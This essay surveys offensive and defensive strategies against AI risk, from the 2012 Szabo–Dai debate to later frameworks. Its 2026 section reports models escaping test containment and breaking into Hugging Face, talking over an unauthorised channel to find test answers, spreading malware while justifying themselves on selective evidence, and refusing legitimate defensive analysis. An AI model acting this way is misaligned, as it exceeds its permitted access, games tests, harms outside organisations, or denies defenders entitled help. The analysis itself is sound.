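# Offensive and defensive strategies for reducing risk from emerging AI

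## Two places to act against risk from AI

People can try to reduce the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two places. Defensive strategies make humanity harder to harm, whatever AI systems exist, for instance by securing computer networks or stockpiling vaccines. Offensive strategies act on the AI itself, by influencing whether and when anyone builds a given system, what goals it has, and who can use it. People in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent such harm, have long disagreed about how much to rely on each, and the answer affects where money, research effort and law should go.

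### What could go wrong

Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It is a stronger notion than artificial general intelligence, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Alignment means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, intend. These two standards differ, since a system can do exactly what its user wants and still do terrible harm to everyone else.

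Alignment is difficult because developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) to collect a coin, which stayed in the same place throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, not to collect the coin, and nobody could tell the difference until the coin moved. In another experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

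AI could cause a catastrophe in at least three ways. One is misuse, where people deliberately use it to do harm. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how researchers in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. A candidate molecule is still a long way from a weapon, since someone has to make it. But part of the worry is that if a great many people have a dangerous tool, just one of them could cause a disaster.

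AI might also pursue unintended goals so competently that people could not stop it. The coin-seeking agent is harmless because it is weak, but Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with agents far more intelligent than their supervisors. Such agents could in some cases rationally seek power as a means to their goals, and might appear to be under control when they were not. According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control in this way only if an AI had the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gave it enough access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others hold that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

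Finally, people can lose control gradually, without any dramatic misbehaviour by AI. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really direct what happens. A bank that lets an AI approve loans gives up very little control, but a society gives up much more if AI systems approve its loans, draft its laws and advise its generals, and nobody remembers how to do the work without them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that competition encourages this reliance, because firms and armies that hold back from automation fear losing to those that do not.

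### From creation to harm

AI that is good at finding flaws in software is one danger that can be traced from its origin to its effects. This skill has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave several of its Claude models the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, but not the fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of that gain may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. But the scores also rose on the nine bugs that no model recognised, where the three models found none, one and five respectively.

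Suppose a company trains such a model, mainly because its customers want help with programming, and sells access to it. A year later another developer releases a model of similar skill that anybody can download, and a criminal gang runs a copy against a hospital's network. The model finds a flaw that the hospital has not repaired, and the gang locks the patient records. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances drive to the next town, and some patients die who would otherwise have lived. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call the five links in this chain development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact.

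Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other users and developers. It can happen even if the first developer is careful, mainly because the cost of building the capability falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues also cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

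An AI agent trying to finish an unrelated task could also break into the hospital without the gang, in which case the third link is the agent's action. Gradual loss of control fits this chain less neatly because there is no break-in, so the choice of what to count as the initial harm is somewhat arbitrary.

Somebody could have intervened at every link. The company could have declined to build a model with this skill, or trained it to refuse suspicious requests. The two developers could have released their models in stages, or kept them on their own servers and cut off customers who broke the rules, which is impossible once the gang has its own copy. Police and courts could have made the attack less attractive. Bernardi and colleagues place punishment at the "use" link because the threat of it can deter crime. The hospital could have required a second proof of identity at login, searched its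 own systems for flaws, and divided its network so that an intruder in one part could not reach the rest. With offline backups, it could have restored the records in days without paying anyone. Bengio and colleagues list most of these precautions as examples of protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks, but add that there is little evidence on how well such measures work against threats from AI.

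Offensive strategies target the stages up to and including diffusion, and defensive strategies target use and what follows. A defensive strategy lowers the harm AI can do while taking as given which AI systems exist and who has them. The hospital's backups and the threat of prison are both defensive. An offensive strategy changes which AI systems come to exist, when, with what goals or in whose hands. It need not involve force. A company that quietly decides against training a certain model is pursuing an offensive strategy by this definition, and so is a researcher who works on alignment, because that work changes what goals the resulting AI will have.

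Climate policy has the same division. Mitigation cuts emissions, the source of the problem, while adaptation, such as building higher sea walls, reduces the damage from whatever warming occurs. Governments and funders do both. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### Three meanings of "offensive"

The word "offensive" is a poor label in one respect, since it has at least two other meanings in the same literature.

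In computer security, "offensive" usually means attacking. When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions "offensive cybersecurity challenges", it refers to exercises in which the model has to break into a machine. Security writers also use "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given field. A technology "favours offence" if it helps attackers more than it helps their targets. This is a known or supposed property of the technology, not an action someone could choose to take. In the remaining sense, going on the offensive means dealing with a danger at its source before it arrives. Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) used the word in a similar way when it called Friendly AI, an older name for a very powerful AI built so that its goals are good for humanity, "an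 offensive approach to the problem of security". Dai glossed this as "take over the world", so this use of the word carried some suggestion of force from the start.

The flaw-finding AI shows how much these meanings can differ. If the hospital's own staff use it to attack their network and then repair what it finds, they are using offence in the security sense as part of a defensive strategy. An agreement among companies never to train such a model is an offensive strategy, though nobody attacks anything. If the model turns out to help attackers more than defenders, the technology favours offence, which is a problem for anyone who relies on defence but doesn't settle what they should do instead. From here on, "offensive strategy" means only a measure at the source. Where an author means attack, or a technology that favours attackers, that will be made clear.

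### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently much of this was hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models were supposed to have no access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that they got around the controls, compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. No human directed them to do this. They were largely looking for the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, over a channel they had no permission to use.

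Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm and four before OpenAI's staff connected the two events. Hugging Face's defences therefore worked, at least in part, while OpenAI's containment failed. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face spotted the attack with its own AI models and then asked Anthropic's Claude models to help with the defence. The Claude models refused because their safety rules treated analysing an attack as equivalent to launching one, so Hugging Face turned to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Limits on what a model will do are an offensive strategy, but in this case they hindered a defender.

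OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered real organisations' systems. In one case, a model published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic at first judged these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access and had treated whatever they reached as part of the exercise.

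In September, after finding a fourth case, Anthropic took much of that back. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. Investigators re-ran the malicious software case from various points with clearer signs that the target was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

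The models in these cases had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its released products. The company found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide the evidence, so the cases should not be read as an AI escaping human control for its own purposes. Still, the same fault appeared in newer models. In a simulated replica, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models took such actions about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic concedes that it is uncertain how well a replica predicts real-world behaviour. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that British researchers recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during separate tests involving real external systems.

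Rapid progress in AI makes the matter more urgent. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, wrote that AI agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. The Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the research organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The estimate covers only one company, and benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in the world. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports some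 disagreement within METR's team. Even at the low end of the interval, defenders have less time than they would have expected a year earlier.

There is also little reason to expect the skill to stay with a few American companies. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to match it soon. Daniel Remler, a former AI policy official at the US State Department, predicted a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos by early 2027 (quoted in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

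The proposals that followed included both offensive and defensive strategies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", an offensive strategy in the sense defined above. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. In response to the same break-ins, Remler wanted companies and the government to give defenders wider access to AI.

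## The 2012 argument: secure the world or build a friendly AI

The debate over whether to change AI or strengthen its potential victims began before the systems that now make it urgent existed. In 2012, computer scientists Nick Szabo and Wei Dai argued about it on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Szabo held that anyone worried about powerful AI should work on computer security. Dai had once agreed, and had written widely used software for that reason, but he no longer thought security would be enough.

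Szabo and Dai had both studied computer science at the University of Washington and had come up with similar ideas about digital money. McCormack (2019), in *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin*, introduces Szabo as the designer of Bit Gold, a proposal for such money, and as a cypherpunk, a member of a loose community that wanted to protect privacy and freedom with cryptography. Dai had joined the same community. They largely agreed about how security works but disagreed about whether it would be enough.

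### Szabo's case for security

Szabo did not see much of a threat. On his blog he argued that specialised programs are generally far better than general ones at any given task, so a general AI would arrive late in an economy already full of superior tools. Horses lost their place to the engine because they owned nothing, whereas people would own these tools and live off the income. But this assumes that owners keep control of their machines. Szabo pointed out that some owners already lose control through poor security, and he called that the real issue.

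Nick Szabo also distrusted the way people argued for AI risk. LessWrong readers debated his objection under the heading *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012). Suppose someone offers a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 billion. Multiplying the two makes the chance worth up to $1 million of effort. Szabo thought this calculation was only as reliable as the probability, which in dramatic predictions usually comes from poor evidence rather than a lottery with known odds. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on Friendly AI, replied that it had never relied on tiny probabilities, because it considered the danger quite likely. Security work would appeal to someone who shared Szabo's doubts because it is useful even if the danger from AI is imaginary, since a network that could keep out a superintelligence would also keep out thieves.

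Later events are evidence against part of this picture, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were general-purpose systems, not specialised malware. Szabo's concern about owners losing control of their machines has proved much more accurate.

His standard for success was symmetric-key cryptography, in which sender and receiver share one secret key that scrambles and unscrambles a message. An attacker without the key can try every possibility, but a 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine testing a trillion trillion keys per second would need about eleven million years to try them all. To do better, the attacker needs a mathematical shortcut. Cryptographers try to rule out shortcuts by using one-way functions, which anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly reverse.

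Cryptographers can then aim to guarantee, roughly, that any attacker who performs at most T steps of computation has at most probability ε of breaking the scheme, where T is enormous and ε is tiny. Because this covers every attacker within the limit, Szabo could write that with equally strong protection against malware, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has". He added the condition that one-way functions exist, which nobody had proved. A LessWrong commenter noted that such functions are only much harder to compute in one direction than the other, and that a better algorithm might close the gap. A superintelligence might be good at finding better algorithms, but if it found none, its intelligence would not help it guess the key.

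### Why Dai gave up on defence

Dai had started from the same hope. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, he recalls reading *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a novel by Vernor Vinge that features a hostile superhuman entity called the Blight. Shortly afterwards he began writing Crypto++, which he believes was the first general-purpose open-source cryptography library. A major reason for his interest in cryptography was a desire to protect people against future entities like the Blight. He then changed his mind, for two reasons. One concerns the economics of security:

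1. An AI smarter than people could attack them in whatever field it chose, physical or virtual.
2. People could hold out only if defence were much easier than attack in all of those fields.
3. Defence is much easier than attack in cryptography, but not in any other field.
4. Therefore people cannot expect to defend their property against a smarter AI.

Dai argued explicitly only for the claim about cryptography and drew his conclusion from it. The other steps are assumptions that he needs. Cryptography favors the defender because adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's search and adds almost no work for the defender. Ordinary software favors the attacker, who needs only one serious flaw, while the defender has to find them all. Dai noted that Szabo had supported his hope of virus-safe computing with a 2004 technical report about Windows XP, yet in 2012 malware could still easily infect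 the latest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs whose whole purpose is security, had contained flaws in the code around their cryptography that made the systems running them vulnerable.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a related point in a 2010 column, which Schneier (2026) revisits. He called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to major network security problems such as the theft of credit card numbers. A thief doesn't need to break the encryption if he can take the numbers from a shop's computer after the shop has decrypted them.

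The economic argument depends on the offence-defence balance, which new technology can shift. AI may shift it, because AI systems are getting better at both finding and patching flaws, as Schneier observes. Szabo refused to put a probability on malware protection ever becoming as strong as cryptography. He thought any number would be false precision, but he considered such protection a clear goal that people could gather evidence for and against.

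Two years later he saw a way to extend the protection of cryptography to some computing. In *The dawn of trustworthy computing* (2014), on his blog Unenumerated, he described a "block chain computer", a virtual machine that many ordinary computers run jointly, protected by cryptography and a consensus procedure. He hoped people would use it for the most crucial parts of their online protocols. This partly answers Dai, but most software would still run on ordinary machines. The block chain computer would also carry out a transfer that an account's owner had been tricked into signing.

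### The fortress

Dai's other reason for giving up on defence would matter even if defence took few resources. To examine what it means to have secure property rights, he imagined living in an impregnable fortress. An unfriendly AI cannot get in, so it sends him an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument, which leads him to abandon his own goals and adopt the AI's. Dai asked whether he would then have kept his property rights.

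In one sense he has stayed secure. The walls are standing, no one has broken in, and he still owns the fortress. But he now uses everything he owns to serve the AI, and it is hard to see what more the AI could have gained by storming the fortress. If this counts as security, then a person can be secure and still lose everything that made security worth having.

Suppose we say that an AI has breached an owner's security when its message persuades him to give away his property. A friend's letter might also persuade an owner, with a good argument, to give half her money to charity. In both cases a person reads a message, thinks about it, changes their mind and freely gives property away, but nobody would call the friend's letter an attack. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask whether the argument was sound and whether the change served what the owner really cared about, and both questions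 involve the owner's goals.

Dai then applied the same trick to one of the owner's robot servants, which starts serving the AI while believing that it still serves the owner. The owner could try to prevent this by recording the robot's software and checking that nobody has altered it, but a robot that learns has to alter its own software, and the check cannot distinguish learning from corruption. Even a robot with unaltered software can act on false information. Closing the fortress to all messages would work better, but the owner could never again trade with or learn from anyone outside.

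With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. To make something secure, people must be able to say what would count as a breach.
2. A smarter AI could take over a person's affairs without forcing any barrier, by changing what the person wants or what the person's machines try to do.
3. Complete security must therefore cover such changes.
4. Only an account of the person's goals can separate subversion from an ordinary change of mind.
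5. Making an AI friendly requires essentially the same account.
6. Therefore solving security completely is essentially equivalent to solving friendliness.

The claim that only an account of goals will do can be challenged. Courts set aside contracts for fraud, threats or undue influence without a general theory of human values. They look mostly at how one party obtained the other's agreement. A defender could try the same approach and forbid certain methods of persuasion, whatever their results. That would catch an AI that lied about facts, but it might not catch Dai's AI, which may use only true statements and a subtle error in reasoning. A court would have to spot the error, and the judges might find the argument as convincing as the owner did.

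A commenter on Dai's post raised a different objection, that some people don't regard their present values as more important than their later ones. If they are content with whatever they come to value later, they have no need to guard their current goals and can reasonably secure only their property. Dai's argument therefore applies only to people who want some of their present values to survive. That is probably most people, at least when the change comes from outside. Someone may not mind growing into different opinions by sixty but still object to an AI changing their opinions for its own benefit.

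The equivalence between complete security and friendliness is also looser than Dai suggested. Protecting the fortress owner requires knowing what it means for her goals to survive. Building a friendly AI that is good for humanity also requires deciding what to do when her goals conflict with her neighbour's. So complete security looks like a large part of the friendliness problem, and perhaps the hardest part, but not all of it. And even if the two problems were equivalent, Dai would still need the economic argument to explain why people should not start with security, since progress on security would also be progress on friendliness.

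### Partial protection

Most useful security is much less general than the kind Dai's argument about goals covers, which is security "at a sufficient level of generality". A hospital that keeps offline backups needs to know which records it wants back, but little else about its goals. Hugging Face noticed the 2026 intrusion without first working out what people ultimately value.

Dai supplied another example when Szabo dismissed talk of an AI's "goals" as hopelessly vague. Dai replied that cryptographers still had competing formal definitions of "secure" after decades of research, and that a scheme could satisfy one of them and still leak information in ways its designer had not anticipated. He meant that nobody should write off a young field because its definitions are unsettled. But the same history suggests that people can get a great deal of protection from an incomplete definition.

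How much partial protection helps depends on how strong the attacker is. Suppose an attacker tries three independent ways into the hospital's network, which work with probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.79. If the hospital completely closes the most promising route, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. But if the attacker is so capable that each route works 99 per cent of the time, closing one lowers the chance of a break-in only from 99.9999 per cent to 99.99 per cent. The figures are hypothetical, but the example shows how Szabo and Dai could both be reasonable. Szabo was thinking mainly of malware and its human owners, while Dai was thinking of something like the Blight.

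Szabo also suggested a way to get some of the benefit of controlling a program's goals without a theory of goals. A postcondition is a statement that must be true once a program has finished. For a program that sorts a list, the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, in the right order. Anybody can check this without knowing how the program works or whether it has goals of its own. Szabo imagined a world in which software always checked postconditions and ignored the output of any program that violated one. This would work well for tasks that people can specify in full, but nobody knows how to write a postcondition for advising a prime minister honestly, and Dai's argument is strongest for jobs like that.

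Another commenter recommended work on the "AI box", an isolated computer meant to keep an untrusted AI from reaching the outside world. Researchers would probably talk to a boxed AI through terminals, which are simple text programs, and the commenter worried that these were written in programming languages prone to security flaws. The commenter also proposed putting traps in the box, such as fake network connections that raise an alarm when the AI tries to use them. Such an alarm might have alerted OpenAI sooner in July 2026. The commenter conceded that a box would not be sufficient, but recommended it as one cheap layer among several, especially for groups that did not expect their AI to become generally intelligent.

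Dai's argument is an objection to security as a complete plan, which is how Szabo had presented it when he called security issues "the only real issues here". One can accept the whole argument about goals and still think the hospital should buy backups, though none of this shows that partial security would stop a superintelligence.

### Law as the other approach

In the comments, Szabo retreated a little from that phrase, calling computer security one of the two most important things to study, along with law. He suspected that law was the offensive approach in Dai's sense, unless Dai meant something more like the military. He argued that no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with law, which a great many clever people had developed over more than a thousand years and tested daily against real people with different values.

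Law can serve either strategy, depending on whether it punishes hackers or bans the training of certain models. Szabo seems to have meant, more broadly, that law governs how others behave, while a wall only keeps them out.

A lawyer in the thread agreed that the common law represented an enormous intellectual investment, but did not think Szabo's conclusion followed. The lawyer argued that law in practice is a set of rules about when to use force, and that the people who apply the force, such as police officers, care relatively little about the abstract principles. Law also has "backdoors" called legislators, because in the United States, Congress can pass a statute that overrides almost any rule judges have made. The lawyer added that most lawyers' daily work has almost nothing to do with the questions that matter for AI. A lawyer might argue about contracts for a whole career without ever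 asking which promises courts ought to enforce.

Another participant raised what seems to be the central issue, which is that restraining someone much weaker is easier than restraining someone strong. Civilian control of the army is therefore a better comparison. Armies in developed countries mostly obey civilians, and coups have become rarer, but the commenter credited changes in ideology and technology more than law. Financial firms often outmanoeuvre their regulators. If people could easily enforce laws on AI systems, the situation would be fairly manageable even if the systems were superhuman and had alien goals, but Szabo gave no reason to expect easy enforcement. Enforcing a law requires somebody stronger than the lawbreaker, so law cannot replace the security advantage that Dai thought people lacked.

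### Breaking into a friendly AI

Dai's economic argument also raises a problem for friendly AI, the alternative he was comparing with security. A commenter asked why a friendly AI would be safe if attackers have the advantage everywhere outside cryptography, since it would be the most valuable target in the world and would stay friendly only until some human worked out how to abuse it.

Dai answered that a friendly AI would have some advantages over ordinary defenders. It could find and fix low-level flaws, such as those in its own processor's design. It could also achieve physical security by taking over the world and moving everyone else into simulated environments, though he was unsure whether that would be harmless and did not want it done if it wasn't. Higher-level weaknesses would remain, and he found these hard to distinguish from failures of friendliness. He therefore thought nobody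 should attempt a friendly AI until its builders had become more intelligent than present-day humans by some safer route.

The reply meets the objection, but it has serious drawbacks. A friendly AI is secure in this scenario because it has already won. It would be vulnerable before then, and afterwards nobody could correct it if it turned out to be less friendly than its makers had hoped. The commenter also thought the builders would be a problem. Under constant threat of hacking and kidnapping, they might give themselves secret control of the AI, use it for protection, and gradually become everyone's jailers. The commenter suggested giving AI to everybody instead, as one armed person cannot take over a room in which everyone else has a gun. This works only if AI doesn't greatly favour whoever attacks first, so the argument again depends on the offence-defence balance.

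Dai thought it highly unlikely that a human team could build a friendly AI in time without unacceptable risk, so he was not proposing that people try. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, he says he promoted intelligence amplification (making people smarter) and argued that working on security is "of little utility". He wanted intelligence amplification largely so that smarter people could later influence which AI came to exist, though it sounds like a defensive strategy because smarter people would be harder to harm.

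### The two words in 2012

Dai introduced the contrast between offensive and defensive in a single sentence of a short post, as "one way to think about" Friendly AI. It is unclear whether anyone had used the words this way before him, but the options themselves were under discussion. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong series that began in early 2012, opened with a list that included forming a Friendly AI team, finding ways to confine an AI, and speeding up some technologies relative to others. Its introduction does not divide measures into offensive and defensive.

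Dai also took part in that debate, and some of his doubts were about what he would soon call the offensive approach. He worried that open research on Friendly AI would help somebody else build an unfriendly AI first. He was also wary of "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions, because he thought it would be much easier to turn an oracle into an unfriendly AI than a friendly one.

Even in their own exchange, Dai and Szabo used "offensive" differently. Dai used it to mean taking over the world, while Szabo applied it to courts and contracts, and neither used it for milder measures at the source. Dai was still citing the argument in November 2025, when he linked to the 2012 post from *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI risk problems that he has tried to make clear to others and that company leaders and policymakers may still need help to see.

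## How the line has been redrawn, and the cases that test it

Other writers have drawn the distinction more carefully than Dai and Szabo did, partly to advise governments and funders on what to pay for. But they have drawn the line in different places, mostly under different names, so the same measure can fall on opposite sides of it depending on the writer.

### Holding the AI fixed

Bernardi and colleagues draw the line most exactly. They describe a chain of five links from development to impact. In their terms, a capability-modifying intervention affects which AI capabilities people develop or how those capabilities spread. Adaptation adjusts other aspects of society to reduce the expected harm, "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

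Under this definition, a measure counts as adaptation to the extent that it would still prevent harm if developers built exactly the same systems and the same people got hold of them. Teaching a company's staff to recognise fraudulent emails would still help, whichever model wrote the emails. A licence requirement for training large models would not, because it works only by changing what developers build.

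Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate all three with spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. If somebody falls for one, the criminal gets into the company's systems, which is the initial harm. He then sells what he finds to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people eventually die as a result.

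Avoidance makes the harmful use itself less likely. The manufacturer could hide its staff's names and contact details to make them harder for the criminal to contact, and the government could threaten the criminal with prison. Military strategists call the first deterrence by denial, because it makes the act harder, and the second deterrence by punishment, because it threatens a penalty.

Defence in this narrow sense means protecting the company when the criminal sends his messages anyway. The company could train its staff and install software that flags suspicious emails. It could also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

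Remedy reduces the damage after an intruder has got in. The company could have planted false documents among the real ones. The government could also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for the foreign state, since stolen documents are often of little use without people who know how the work is done. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post from the same project, changes the example to a financial scam, which has the more familiar remedy of repaying victims through insurance or compensation.

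Which of these three kinds a measure belongs to depends on what one calls the initial harm. If the initial harm is the foreign state building the weapon, rather than the criminal reading the files, then planting false documents becomes defence. Bernardi and colleagues accept that a case can fit their chain in several equally valid ways. The choice seldom matters, because the measure usually counts as adaptation either way.

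In the comparison with climate policy, developing and spreading a dangerous capability corresponds to emitting carbon dioxide. One difference is that a sea wall has little effect on emissions, whereas good adaptation to AI would make it safer to release models openly, and so might change how capabilities spread. The definition leaves out this feedback by design.

They also use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, finding responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. The lessons on fraudulent emails are adaptation, while an agency that notices a new kind of fraud and organises the lessons is part of resilience.

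### Sheep and wolves

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew a different contrast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a scenario in which superhuman AI leads within a few years either to something like utopia or to the death of nearly everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued that people should put more effort into protection, and that protective technology should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less.

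Armouring the sheep means making potential victims harder to hurt, for example with cleaner indoor air or more secure software. Hunting wolves means finding dangerous actors and stopping them before they act. Buterin had in mind an extreme form of this, in which one dominant power watches everybody. Some people think this would be necessary if a future technology let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Buterin objected that such a system cannot work in a world without a dominant power, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it against people.

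Buterin counts both flavours as defence. He lists alignment work and slowing down superintelligence separately, and calls both "still good". He therefore draws one line around defence and another within it, and the inner line separates measures that Bernardi and colleagues group together. For example, they recommend international agreements on detecting, tracking and prosecuting terrorists who use AI to attack power grids. This is adaptation, because arresting a hacker doesn't change any AI system. For Buterin it is closer to hunting wolves, because it targets the attacker and leaves the grid as vulnerable as before.

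Neither is mistaken, because they ask different questions. Bernardi and colleagues ask what can still be done once a capability has spread, while Buterin asks who will gain power over whom. His objection is much stronger against universal surveillance than against ordinary detective work.

### Sorting by time

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto Barten and Sammy Martin consider a world where many actors have powerful AI, and sort measures by whether they apply before or after deployment. Before deployment, people can use treaties, laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and developers' tests of their own models. After deployment, they can use cybersecurity, protection against disease and support for human decision-makers. A less familiar suggestion is to have well-behaved AI systems occupy profitable niches in the economy, so that a hostile system has fewer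 resources to take.

Barten and Martin use "deployment" to mean the moment when a misaligned or hostile AI agent first tries to achieve some goal, whereas developers generally use it to mean release to customers. Under their definition, a model that breaks out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, is past deployment even if no customer has ever used it. They don't keep to this meaning throughout, since they also describe a "pre-deployment" attack that an AI launches from inside the lab.

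Offensive strategies often come before deployment and defensive ones after, because it is easiest to influence an AI system before it acts. But a defensive strategy can also come before deployment. For example, companies that manufacture DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Barten and Martin label better screening as pre-deployment, but it is defensive because it changes no AI system.

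Hospital backups are also hard to classify, because staff make them before an attack but use them afterwards. Sorting them by time means choosing between when the work is done and when it helps. Bernardi and colleagues go by the effect, which is why they count punishment as avoidance.

Barten and Martin also distinguish measures by the AI they need. Some need none, others need AI too weak to take over the world, and a few need AI that could take over but reliably does what its operators intend. This distinction is useful because calling a measure "defence" can obscure what it requires. For example, a plan to stop a rogue superintelligence with an obedient one protects people only if somebody builds the obedient one first.

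For practical purposes, they regroup the measures into three "pillars": protection in particular fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and policy, and support for decision-makers. The AI safety and policy pillar includes both offensive and defensive measures. International limits on development change which AI systems exist, while monitoring deals with those already at large.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, look at how far a disaster has progressed. Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all. Response makes it less likely that a catastrophe grows into a global one, and resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, either by killing everybody or by preventing a long-term recovery. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as

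p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If the three values were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, p would be 0.01. Halving any one of them would bring p down to 0.005, so they recommend asking which factor people can halve most often with the resources they have. This will often not be a factor close to 1. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for instance, g is nearly 1 and hardly anyone can change it, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

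One of their examples is an AI that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They class the last stage of this scenario as an "agency" risk, in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike a virus, an agent might work out people's plans for survival, including where their shelters are, and act against them.

Prevention covers too much to be equated with offensive strategy. It includes both deciding not to build a dangerous AI and making a power grid so secure that a gang using such an AI never causes a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call all three stages "defence layers", including the decision not to build, and they admit that the boundaries between them "aren't crisp".

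Papers use the word "resilience" differently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use it for surviving a global catastrophe, and Bernardi and colleagues use it for the capacity to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more broadly, for the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. If three funders each promised to spend money on resilience, one might therefore pay for an underground refuge, another for an agency that tracks new risks, and the third for better spam filters.

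The headings can also hide the line altogether. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) places research on societal resilience under "control", the same heading that covers monitoring how developers manage the risks of their systems. This grouping makes sense for organising research, since both are about what to do when a system may misbehave, but it doesn't separate monitoring developers from protecting the public.

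### Changing the order of inventions

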